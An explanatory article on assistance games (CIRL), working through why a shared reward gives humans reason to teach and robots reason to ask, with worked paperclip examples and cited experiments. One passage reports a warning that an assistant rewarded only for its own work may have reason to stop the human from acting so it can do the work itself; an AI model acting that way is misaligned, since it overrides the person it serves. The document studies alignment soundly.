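# Why assistance games make humans teach and robots ask questions without either being programmed to do so

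## The assistance game and the claim made about it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards a shared goal that only the person knows. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use it to study value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to act on what people want and not on a faulty description of it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its present form and its first name, which many authors still shorten to CIRL.

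The paper uses an example about coffee to explain what the game is for. Someone gets up and makes a cup while a household robot watches. The usual way to learn from such a scene is inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts from behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it, assuming the person was pursuing that reward well. After a few mornings, an IRL program could work out that this person values coffee.

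In an assistance game, the robot has the fixed objective of earning reward for the person, and it learns over time what that reward is. If it instead adopted the reward function it inferred from a person who wants coffee, it would want coffee for itself.

The other problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make coffee. The person never opens the cupboard with the spare supplies, because today she doesn't need them, and she never leaves the pot too long on the heating plate, so the robot never sees what to do about it. If she wanted help tomorrow, she would explain the steps and show the robot where things are. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or brew an undrinkable first cup. IRL doesn't model any of this, because it assumes the person's behaviour is an *expert demonstration*, meaning behaviour that is best for the task alone,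 regardless of what the robot learns from it.

### The definition

The assistance game puts the person and the robot into one decision problem as two players. It has these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in (beans in the cupboard, pot on the plate, cup full or empty);
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
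- Θ, the set of possible goal parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one; only the human sees it, and it stays the same throughout the game;
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which both players receive;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability distribution that supplies the starting state and the goal, and which both players know;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

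The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The robot can base its choices on the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, so it can't work out the goal from its own score.

In the 2016 version, both players choose at the same moment. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets the human act first within each step, so the robot sees her action before choosing its own. This order affects when teaching can help. If γ is 0, later steps don't count, so when both players move at once, nothing the robot learns in a step is useful. If the human moves first, the robot can use her hint within the same step, and teaching may help even when γ is 0.

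A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *policy pair* is one rule for the human and one for the robot. The value of a pair is its expected discounted reward,

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ],

where the average runs over starting states, goals, and whatever chance the world and the policies contain. There is one J for the two players. They can't disagree about which outcome is better, only fail to reach it.

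### Beliefs, and what an action reveals

The robot's *belief* is just a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The robot updates it by Bayes' rule each time the human acts. For example, suppose θ is either "strong" or "weak", equally likely at the start, and the human picks up a large scoop or a small one. The scoop that matches θ is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0.

To learn from the scoop, the robot needs a model of how she chooses. A common model treats her as *Boltzmann-rational*: she takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its value), so better actions are more likely but not certain. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks well. At β = 1, she takes the large scoop with probability 0.73 if she wants strong coffee and 0.27 if she wants weak, and a robot that sees the large scoop raises its belief in "strong" from 0.5 to 0.73. At β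 = 3, the belief rises to 0.95. At β = 0, she chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. As β grows without limit, she takes only the best actions, like the expert demonstrator in IRL.

In general,

new belief in θ ∝ (probability that the human takes this action if θ is her goal) × (old belief in θ).

The middle factor is the human's policy, so an action has no meaning by itself. If she took the large scoop whatever she wanted, taking it would not change the belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac single out as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in belief depends on everything the human would have done under other goals, as well as on what she did. Most of what can go right or wrong between a teacher and a learner in these models comes from the human's policy.

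In the basic game, only the robot is uncertain about the goal, so it is wrong to describe the game as "mutual uncertainty", as writers sometimes do. The human knows θ and sees the state of the world. She also knows the prior and sees every action, so for any given human policy she can compute the robot's belief as well as the robot can.

Other models do limit what the human knows. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), each player sees only part of the world, though the human still knows θ. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the human is herself still learning. Such changes require more computation. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher recalls that CIRL had one hidden variable, usually of low dimension, while the robot in his own variant had to track the human's beliefs,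 a far larger hidden variable that made the best robot policy hard to find.

### Best responses and equilibria

A *best response* is a policy that gives the highest J when the other player's policy is held fixed. An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. The optimal pair, the one with the highest J, is always an equilibrium. If the human could do better by changing only her own policy, the new pair would have a higher J, so the original pair would not have been optimal. The same argument applies to the robot.

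The converse fails, because two policies can be best responses to each other without being optimal. In the coffee example, the human might also have two mugs, red and blue, which make no difference to the taste. The robot brews strong or weak, and a correct brew earns 1. If she sets out the red mug when she wants strong coffee and the blue one when she wants weak, and the robot brews accordingly, the pair earns 1 every time. But if the robot always brews strong and the human always sets out the blue mug, the pair earns one half on average. She gains nothing by varying the mug, because the robot ignores it, and the robot gains nothing by responding to the mug, because it never varies with her wishes. These policies are therefore an equilibrium, even though the human teaches the robot nothing. Teaching is to be expected in an optimal pair, but there may be more than one. Emmons and colleagues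 point out that a game can have several optimal pairs, with different ways of communicating.

### The claim

Immediately after defining the game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that because both players share one reward function, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, "without explicitly encoding these as objectives of the actors".

The robot can use what it learns about θ today to act better tomorrow, and the human shares in tomorrow's reward. Her action is therefore valuable both for its effect in the kitchen and for its effect on the robot's belief about θ. The robot makes no coffee by asking about the steam button, but the answer may improve every later cup. The reward function includes no bonus for explaining, asking or being certain.

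This sets the game apart from optimal teaching, also called machine teaching, where a researcher takes a learning algorithm as given and looks for the examples that train it most efficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss a 2012 case by Cakmak and Lopes, in which a teacher chooses the starting points of demonstrations to minimise the learner's uncertainty about a reward function. In an assistance game, that teacher would be a human who greedily reduces the robot's uncertainty, which only approximates playing well. The two strategies differ when information is useless or takes too much effort to convey. If the robot can't reach the mugs and nothing else it does depends on their colour, a human in an assistance game has no reason to convey that she prefers blue, but a teacher who wants an accurate learner does.

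The other comparison is with an earlier model of assistance. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) also describe a person with a hidden goal and an assistant that sees her actions. They tested the model on guessing which folder a computer user is heading for and offering shortcuts. Their definition, like the assistance game's, includes states, goals, two sets of actions and a reward, but it also includes the person's policy. That policy may be good or bad, but it is an input, and the model assumes the person is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". The assistant therefore treats her as part of the environment. A fixed policy doesn't respond to incentives, so the model doesn't address whether she would gain by teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this as the key difference between the two models.

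So they mainly added the human's half of the claim. The robot's half was already present in the older model, where the assistant's best action maximises the immediate expected reward plus the value of the resulting belief. The second term can give the assistant a reason to gather information, but it doesn't always. Fern and colleagues study a restricted version in which the assistant offers help before each of the person's actions and earns a bonus when the help fits. They prove that a short-sighted assistant does as well as a far-sighted one if each goal leaves the person only one good action in each state. Her next action will be the same whatever the assistant offers, so the assistant gets the evidence about her goal without having to seek it.

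### A theorem and two forecasts

People who repeat the claim can mean quite different things by it, and the evidence for one meaning is often no evidence for another.

The mathematical version of the claim concerns optimal policy pairs and best responses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, using a toy game about paperclips and staples, that there are games in which a human facing a robot that expects expert demonstrations does best by giving something other than an expert demonstration. They write that optimal solutions in general "may involve" active instruction and active learning. The "may" is needed because the best pair contains no teaching if the robot already knows θ, or if nothing it can do depends on θ. No experiment could refute this version of the claim. One can only ask how many situations of interest satisfy its conditions.

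The claim can also be a forecast about people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, rather than demonstrations that earn the most reward. This forecast requires much more than the theorem, because the user must realise that the robot is learning, have some idea of how it learns, and care enough about later reward to give some up now. The experiments in the 2016 paper used simulated demonstrators, so they don't test whether people meet those conditions.

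The claim also includes a prediction that running a learning algorithm on a shared reward will produce teaching and asking. The evidence for this is mixed. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained two neural networks together, one as the principal (the human's role) and one as the assistant, with a reward of +1 for each object of the right class and −1 for each wrong one. One of its experiments tested whether the assistant would act to gather information. According to Emmons and colleagues' summary of the result, the networks invent strategies for sharing information, seeking it and answering questions.

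*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) at first got a different result in a larger game, a simplified version of Minecraft in which the human sees the plan of a house and the assistant does not. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a fixed simulated human built essentially none of the house. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong because it didn't know the plan, and they reduced the reward, so it learned to do nothing. In the same game with the same shared reward, an algorithm that learns to predict the goal separately from choosing actions produced an assistant that built 27 per cent of the house and saved the simulated human 42 actions out of about 200. A shared reward gives the assistant a reason to help, but it doesn't guarantee that a given algorithm will learn to do so.

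A human and an assistant who learn separately cannot count on reaching the optimal pair that the theorem describes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies two such learners over many rounds, with a goal in each round that only the human sees. It gives efficient algorithms that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best fixed policy pair. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, on a standard assumption of complexity theory. This is a worst-case bound, and many games will be easier.

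### What the designer still supplies

Teaching and asking may need no objective of their own, but other things have to be in place before they can follow from anything.

The game assumes that the robot earns exactly the reward the human earns, but the theory doesn't show how to build a robot for which this is true. Even small departures from this assumption matter. When PPO failed, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, to make the signal less noisy. This helped slightly, but they warn that it is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because such an assistant may have a reason to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

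Someone also has to specify Θ and the prior. If the true goal is missing from Θ, or has prior probability zero, no amount of evidence will lead the robot to it. The Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but all of them are arrangements of blocks, so the robot can't learn that the human wants anything else.

The action sets determine what form teaching and asking can take. A robot can ask a question only if one of its actions can serve as a question and one of the human's actions can serve as an answer. The Minecraft players can move, place a block, break a block or wait, but they can't use words. The human can, however, break a block that the assistant has put in the wrong place. The trained assistant learned from such corrections and went on to break the other wrong blocks itself.

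The last component is the model of the human. In theory it isn't needed, because an optimal pair of policies already includes the human's. But a robot meant for real people needs one, because real people won't follow the policy that the solution assigns them. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of them. The models trained purely to earn reward built much faster than the people did and predicted their actions badly. In simulations, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* found that a robot that mistook a still-learning human for a nearly optimal one could leave her worse off than having no robot.

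### Why one planner can stand in for two players

Planning for two players who know different things is hard in general. The general problem is called a decentralised POMDP, and the standard algorithms for its class of problems take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier, for a reason that also explains why the robot's belief matters so much.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of one agent that acts over time without seeing the full state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a POMDP by adding an imaginary coordinator, a device from control theory. The coordinator sees the states and actions that both players see, but not θ. At each step it gives the robot an action. The right action for the human depends on θ, so the coordinator gives her a rule that specifies an action for each goal she might have. She takes the action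 that the rule specifies for her actual goal, and the coordinator uses that action to update its probabilities for θ.

With two goals and two scoops, there are four such rules. "Take the scoop that matches" and "take the scoop that doesn't match" both reveal θ completely, but the second makes the wrong coffee. "Always take the large one" reveals nothing about θ. When the coordinator chooses a rule, it determines both what the human's action will do in the world and how much the action will reveal, and it weighs the two in a single sum. One player's teaching has become a single agent's information-gathering, as has the robot's asking of questions.

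The belief now suffices by a standard fact about POMDPs. To act optimally, an agent that can't see the full state needs to remember only the probabilities it assigns to the hidden part, given everything so far. If two histories lead to the same visible state and the same probabilities, the same choice is optimal after both. Here only θ is hidden, and the coordinator has exactly the robot's information, so its probabilities are the robot's belief. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot looks only at the current state and its belief, and the human looks only at the state, the robot's belief and her own goal. The robot's next action need not depend on whether it learned that she likes strong coffee from a scoop or from a grimace.

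The human's optimal policy generally depends on the robot's belief as well as on the state and θ, because a person who has already made herself understood can stop explaining and get on with the job. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the belief out to keep their model simple. They cite the 2016 paper for an optimal human policy that needs only the state and θ, but the result in that paper includes the belief.

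The reduced problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, exponentially fewer than the general case. The difficulty now lies in the number of possible rules. Even with three human actions and ten goals, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, at every step. The construction also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the human sees θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality.

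Practical work therefore tends to use a different reduction, which Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Shah and others in 2020. This reduction fixes the human's policy, treats her as part of the environment, and solves for the robot's best response. The resulting problem is also a POMDP, with the robot as the only agent, and is close to the model of Fern and colleagues. It is also hard to solve; they proved that exact planning in their model is about as hard as in POMDPs generally, even when the actions have no random effects. Solving it can show when a robot should ask and when it should wait, but not that a human should teach, because her policy, chosen in advance, already determines whether she does.

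## Why the human teaches

To find out whether the human would gain by teaching, we have to fix the robot's policy instead of hers and work out what she would do if she knew how the robot learns.

### What an action is worth

Suppose the robot watches the human act once and then acts itself. Her action a changes its belief from b to b′. The action is then worth

Q(a) = R(a; θ) + γ · W(b′; θ),

where R is the reward from the action itself and W is the reward from whatever the robot goes on to do with the belief b′. The robot chooses by its belief, but W scores its choices by the true θ, because that is the reward both players receive. So the human may be able to see that the robot is about to make a mistake, and her own action may be her only means of preventing it.

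An expert demonstrator takes the action e with the highest R. A human who counts both terms will take some other action t whenever

γ · [W(b′ after t; θ) − W(b′ after e; θ)] > R(e; θ) − R(t; θ).

The right-hand side is what the human loses by teaching, and the left-hand side is what the human gains. In this model, teaching just means giving up some of the first term for more of the second.

Speech is an extreme case, because telling a robot how you like your coffee doesn't make any coffee. All the value of the sentence is in W. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the 2016 paper, says in an interview with Filan (2021) that if people act for the task alone, as IRL assumes, they can't describe a goal in words and can only show the system how they would like it to talk. He says communicating a goal makes sense only if the person considers how it will affect the system's later behaviour.

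### Paperclips and staples

For their proof, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game small enough to solve by hand. It is an *apprenticeship game*, in which the robot can watch the human during a learning phase and then works alone during a deployment phase. In this game, each phase consists of a single action.

The human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Making 50 of each produces 100 items instead of 90, so it is the robot's best choice when she values the two about equally.

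Suppose the robot reads her action as an expert demonstration. Such a robot is often called *literal*. An expert makes two staples if θ is below ½ and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly ½ all three of her options are worth 1, and in the paper she makes one of each.

In the deployment phase the robot has nothing more to learn, and the reward is linear in θ, so it should act as if θ were the mean of its belief (Theorem 2 of the paper). If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies below ½, with a mean of ¼. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 in expectation, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so it makes staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is ½. Fifty of each are then worth 50, while 90 of either kind are worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

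A true expert makes one of each with probability zero, so if the robot expects no noise, its interpretation of that action is only a convention. If it expects a little noise, it can infer θ from the action. A Boltzmann-rational human is most likely to make one of each when θ is near ½, and equally likely to do it at equal distances on either side, so the mean is still ½ and the robot still makes 50 of each.

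A human who knows all this is really choosing between three totals:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Reward from her action | Reward from the robot's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | 2(1 − θ) | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | 2θ | 90θ | 92θ |

Making one of each beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. It beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446. She therefore makes one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, while an expert would do so only at θ = ½.

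When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. If she had made two staples, the robot would have made 90 more, worth 45.9. When she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The robot's output is then worth 4.1 more to her, about two hundred times the 0.02 she gave up.

Theorem 3 of the paper states the general result. Write π^E for the expert's policy and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. There are apprenticeship games in which

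br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

When the human acts as an expert, the robot's best response is to read her actions literally, but she can then do better by acting differently. The usual pairing of an expert demonstrator with a robot that learns by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is therefore not an equilibrium in assistance games.

In the paperclip game, one change of policy is enough to reach an equilibrium. Once the human starts teaching, the literal robot's beliefs are slightly wrong. It interprets one of each as meaning that θ is exactly ½, when θ could be anywhere between 0.446 and 0.554. But the mean of that range is also ½, so the robot still does the right thing and has no reason to change. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives the full proof.

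### How much the teaching is worth

The paper and the dissertation give the thresholds but not the average rewards, which can be calculated from the same numbers. With expert demonstrations the team earns 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. That larger value averages ¾, so the team averages 69.00. The gain from teaching rises linearly from zero at the lower threshold to 5 at θ = ½, then falls linearly to zero at the upper threshold. Plotted against θ, the gain forms a triangle with base 10/92, height 5 and area 0.27, so teaching raises the average to about 69.27. If the robot knew θ from the start, the human could always make what suited her and the average would be about 69.28.

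Teaching thus recovers about 98 per cent of the reward lost to the robot's ignorance. Nearly all of the remaining loss is the fractions of an item the human forgoes when she teaches by making one of each. But the robot's ignorance makes little difference in this game. Expert demonstrations already achieve more than 99 per cent of the maximum reward, because the human needs to teach only when she is close to indifferent, which happens about 11 per cent of the time. The theorem is only that such games exist, so any positive gain is enough to prove it, and it doesn't show how much teaching matters in other games.

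What the game does show clearly is how the incentive depends on the robot's later work. Multiply everything the robot can make by a factor k. The human now compares (2 + 90k)θ with 1 + 50k, and the range of θ in which she teaches has width

10k / (2 + 90k).

At k = 1 the width is 10/92, as before. At k = 1/45 the robot can make two of a single item, just as she can, and the width is 1/18, or about 0.056. As k grows without limit, the width approaches 1/9, which is the full range from 4/9 to 5/9 where 50 of each is the robot's best output. When k is very large, her own two items hardly count and her action is almost purely a message. At k = 0 the robot can do nothing, the width is zero, and she behaves exactly like an expert.

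The robot's reward arrives one step after the human's, so multiplying it by the discount factor γ has the same effect as multiplying the robot's output by k. An impatient human therefore teaches over a narrower range.

### When the incentive disappears

The human has a reason to teach only if the robot will act later and its choice will depend on what it has learned. She must also have an informative action whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and she must be able to predict what the robot will infer from it.

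The case k = 0 fails the first of these conditions, as does a demonstration for a robot that its owner is about to switch off permanently. The robot's belief may become more accurate, but nobody gains any reward from it.

The robot's belief can also change without changing what it does. Suppose the robot could make 60 of a single item instead of 90. After seeing the human make two staples, it still puts the mean of θ at ¼, but 60 staples are now worth only 45, while 50 of each item are worth 50. After two paperclips, the same is true with the items swapped. The robot makes 50 of each whatever she does, so she may as well make what she likes best.

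Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a case in which this does damage. A human and a robot build a shape out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The human wants the remaining two either both at the side or one at the side and one on top. She places a block, and then the robot places the last one. A correct block scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. Suppose she wants both at the side, and the robot's prior probability for that goal is b.

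She puts her block at the side. A perfect expert with her goal would certainly do that, and an expert with the other goal would do it half the time, since either block could go first. The literal robot's belief in her goal therefore rises to

2b / (1 + b).

If b was 0.2, it rises to 0.33, but the robot still considers the other shape more likely and puts the last block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side. Either way it completes the wrong shape, and the team earns 0 instead of 2. This happens whenever b is below ⅓. Treating her as more reliable doesn't help, because the formula is already based on her never making a mistake. A robot that expected her to teach could avoid this failure, but she gains nothing by trying to teach a literal robot.

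The third condition can fail because no action would inform the robot, or because the informative one sacrifices too much reward. The dissertation gives an example of the first kind, set on a grid of grass, dirt, lava and a target. The two possible goals differ only in whether lava is good or bad. The demonstration doesn't involve lava, but afterwards the robot must choose between a map with lava and a map without it. Several routes through the demonstration are equally good, and the robot assumes that the human picks among them at random. Nothing she does can then affect its choice of map, so she has no reason to teach and takes any good route. As with the coloured mugs, the two policies are best responses to each other, but the team does worse than it could. If the robot treated one route as meaning "lava is good" and another as meaning "lava is bad", she could tell it what she wanted without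 losing any reward.

The human teaches when the robot's better choice is worth more than what she gives up to teach it. In the paperclip example with θ at 0.45, she would like the robot to make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, but getting it to do so means giving up 0.1 in value. At k = 1, the robot's better choice is worth an extra 0.5, so she accepts the loss. At k = 0.1, it is worth only an extra 0.05, so she makes two staples and lets the robot get it slightly wrong. Teaching can also require attention and effort. In a different model, Hadfield-Menell lets the human choose how reliably she acts, and notes that being more reliable typically takes more of both.

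Sometimes the human can teach without doing any extra work. In the dissertation's cooking game, she wants either a sandwich (two pieces of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat and two tomatoes). In each round she and the robot each prepare one ingredient, and the robot starts with bread, which both recipes need. She could reasonably start with meat, which both recipes also need, but the robot would then have to guess what to prepare next. If she starts with bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, the robot knows which meal she wants, and they are certain to finish in two rounds instead of three. She only prepares sooner an ingredient she had to prepare anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this "zero-cost pedagogy", meaning that the human can signal every goal with an action that still lets the team do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.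 The block game also has this property if the robot interprets her actions in the right way. This seems to me the most favourable case for the theory, since even a small benefit then makes teaching worthwhile.

Finally, the human needs some idea of how the robot will interpret her action, though she doesn't need to be certain. Suppose that at θ = 0.49 she thinks that if she makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot may respond by making 50 of each, but may also misunderstand and make 90 paperclips. Making one of each is still the better choice if she thinks the probability that the robot will make 50 of each is above about 0.31, but below that she should make only staples.

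*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) examines how much a teacher loses by predicting badly. The learner has to work out how much a person values various features of a robot's movements from pairs of movements in which one is marked as better. If the learner chooses the pairs, it doesn't know the answers in advance, so on average it can't do better than halve the remaining possibilities each time. A teacher who knows the answer can choose pairs that rule out more than half. In simulations, a teacher who also knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds. But when four teachers took turns without seeing what the others had taught, their pictures of the learner went out of date, so they spent rounds on things it already knew and lost part of the advantage.

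This is machine teaching, where the teacher has no other reward to weigh against teaching, so the result can't show whether a human in an assistance game would choose to teach. It does show that the benefit of teaching, the left-hand side of the inequality, shrinks as the teacher's predictions get worse.

### A robot on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried the idea on a problem too large to solve by hand. A robot moves around a grid where some areas are worth more than others. In the first half of the game, the human steers the robot while it watches. In the second half, the robot starts from a random position and steers itself. The reward at each cell is a weighted sum of features, where each feature measures the cell's closeness to a known point on the map and θ is the list of weights.

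The human in this experiment is an algorithm. It comes in two versions, an expert that steers for the most reward and a teacher that approximates the best response to the robot. The exact best response would require planning over every belief the robot might come to hold. The approximation uses the fact that the robot, when it runs this kind of IRL, tries to match the features it saw in the demonstration. The teacher first works out which features the robot would expect to see, on average, from somebody with her θ. It then picks the path τ that maximises

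φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) stands for the features along the path and φ_θ for the expected ones. The first term is the reward collected on the way, and the second is a penalty for giving a misleading picture. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up for a better picture, and the experimenters tuned it beforehand. It is the same trade as in the paperclip game, with a rough stand-in for the value of what the robot learns.

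In the paper's illustrated example, the map has two good areas. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the highest reward is. The teacher visits both, so the robot learns the map much more accurately.

The experimenters repeated this with 500 different settings of θ, for maps with 3 features and maps with 10, and used three measures. *Regret* is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. The KL divergence measures how far the behaviour implied by the estimate is from the behaviour implied by the truth. The last measure is the plain distance between the estimated and true rewards. Lower is better on all three, and the averages are in the dissertation:

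| Features | Demonstrator | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Teacher | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Teacher | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

The teacher did better on every measure. It removed almost all of the regret with 3 features and nearly three quarters with 10, even though the robot's estimate of the rewards was only slightly more accurate than before in the 10-feature case. This fits the theory quite well, since accuracy has no value of its own in the game.

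However, all three measures concern the robot after the demonstration, and none includes the reward the teacher gave up while steering. So the experiment shows that a literal robot does much better after a lesson designed for it, which is only the left-hand side of the inequality. The simulated teacher also knew θ exactly and which learning algorithm the robot was running. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell names people's cognitive limits as one of the biggest limits on communicating goals deliberately.

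### Why it helps to expect a few mistakes

In a follow-up, the experimenters kept the same teacher and varied how well the robot expected her to steer. The learning algorithm sets this expectation with a parameter, λ, which plays the role of β. Regret was lowest at a middling value of λ, so the robot did best when it did not expect perfection, even from such a skilful teacher.

At λ = 0, as at β = 0, the robot learns nothing. The paperclip game has a milder version of this. If the robot models the human as Boltzmann-rational with β below about 0.34, seeing the human make two staples no longer moves the mean of θ enough to change the robot's choice, and the robot makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples every time.

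At the other end, a robot that expects perfect steering expects the same path for many values of θ. If a second good area isn't worth a detour, the best path is the same whether that area is nearly as good as the first or much worse, so the human can't show the robot which is true. A robot that expects good but imperfect steering expects a person to visit the second area more often the better it is, so the human can use steering to show the robot how good that area is.

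Later work found that the same mechanism operates when nobody is trying to teach. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various decision-making flaws and gave the robot the correct model of each flaw. In small random problems with 64 possible rewards, every kind of flaw but one could be set so that the robot, given enough data, learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. Ordinary Boltzmann noise, at β = 10, was among the most informative flaws. In one of their examples, a rational driver merging into traffic makes the same manoeuvre whether she likes to go fast or slowly, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals her preference.

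This works only if the robot has the right model of how the person behaves. When Chan and colleagues had the robot treat systematic biases as noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

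## Why the robot asks, and when it stops

Asking a question produces nothing by itself, and it takes up the human's time and delays the work. A robot that maximises the shared reward should therefore ask only if the answer might lead it to do something better. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the *value of information*.

### The rule for asking

Let V(b) be the most reward the robot can expect if it acts at once on its belief b:

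V(b) = max over actions a of E[R(a; θ)], with θ drawn from b.

If the robot asks a question q first, it hears some answer o and its belief becomes b_o. The question is then worth

VOI(q) = Σ P(o) · V(b_o) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers and P(o) is the probability the robot gives to each. If asking costs c in shared reward, the robot should ask when VOI(q) > c. If asking also delays the work by a step, the condition is stricter:

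γ · Σ P(o) · V(b_o) − V(b) > c.

The value of information is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. It is zero when the same action is best after every answer. The robot asks because V(b_o), the value of its belief after answer o, is calculated from the same reward that the human receives.

All the probabilities in the formula are the robot's own, so VOI is the gain the robot expects and may be far from the gain it would actually get.

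### Questions about paperclips

In the paperclip game without the human's demonstration, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. The mean of θ is ½, so 90 of either item have an expected value of 45. The robot makes 50 of each because they are worth 50.

If the robot knew θ exactly, it would make staples when θ is below 4/9, paperclips when θ is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between, for an average payoff of 67.78. A full answer would therefore raise its average payoff by 17.78, so the robot should ask if asking would reduce that payoff by less than 17.78.

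A much cruder question, whether θ is more than ½, is worth nearly as much. It amounts to asking which item the human prefers, and the answer moves the mean of θ to ¾ or ¼. Either way, 90 of the preferred item have an expected value of 67.5, so the question is worth 17.5.

Asking whether θ is more than 0.9 is worth much less. A "yes" comes one time in ten and raises the robot's expected earnings to 85.5. A "no" lowers the mean of θ to 0.45, where 50 of each is still the best choice. Expected earnings with the question are therefore 53.55, a gain of 3.55. If waiting for the answer discounts the robot's reward by a tenth, they fall to 48.2, and the robot does better not to ask even if asking has no other penalty.

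These values are for a human who answers literally. But she shares the reward, so she may do better by answering differently. Suppose θ is 0.7 and the robot asks whether it is more than 0.9. An honest "no" gets her 50 of each, worth 50, while "yes" gets her 90 paperclips, worth 63. If the robot believes her answer, she should say "yes" whenever θ is above 5/9, and the question is then worth 8.89 instead of 3.55. She is using her answer to teach the robot, as she did with her two items in the demonstration.

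Some questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the robot asks whether θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9. Both answers leave the mean at ½, so the robot makes 50 of each item either way. But if it also asks which item she prefers, the two answers always identify the best action, and the pair is worth the full 17.78. A robot that judges each question separately can miss such pairs. In a longer game, V(b_o) therefore has to include the value of any questions the robot would ask next.

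If each question reduces the reward by 1, the robot asks which item she prefers and then stops, because the other question would add only 0.28. It stops even though it has narrowed θ only to half the range.

### Why not reward curiosity?

A designer could also get a robot to ask questions by paying it a bonus for information. The usual unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Suppose θ also records which of two mugs the human likes, red or blue with equal probability, though the robot never touches the mugs. Bits and reward then rank the questions quite differently:

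| Question | Information (bits) | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Is θ more than ½? | 1.00 | 17.50 |
| Is θ more than 0.9? | 0.47 | 3.55 |
| Is θ between ¼ and ¾? | 1.00 | 0 |
| Do you prefer the blue mug? | 1.00 | 0 |

Asking about the range from ¼ to ¾ would tell the robot whether she has a strong preference between paperclips and staples, which is the preference that matters for the job. But the answer has no value, because the robot acts on the mean of θ, which is ½ either way. So restricting the bonus to information about relevant parts of the goal isn't enough.

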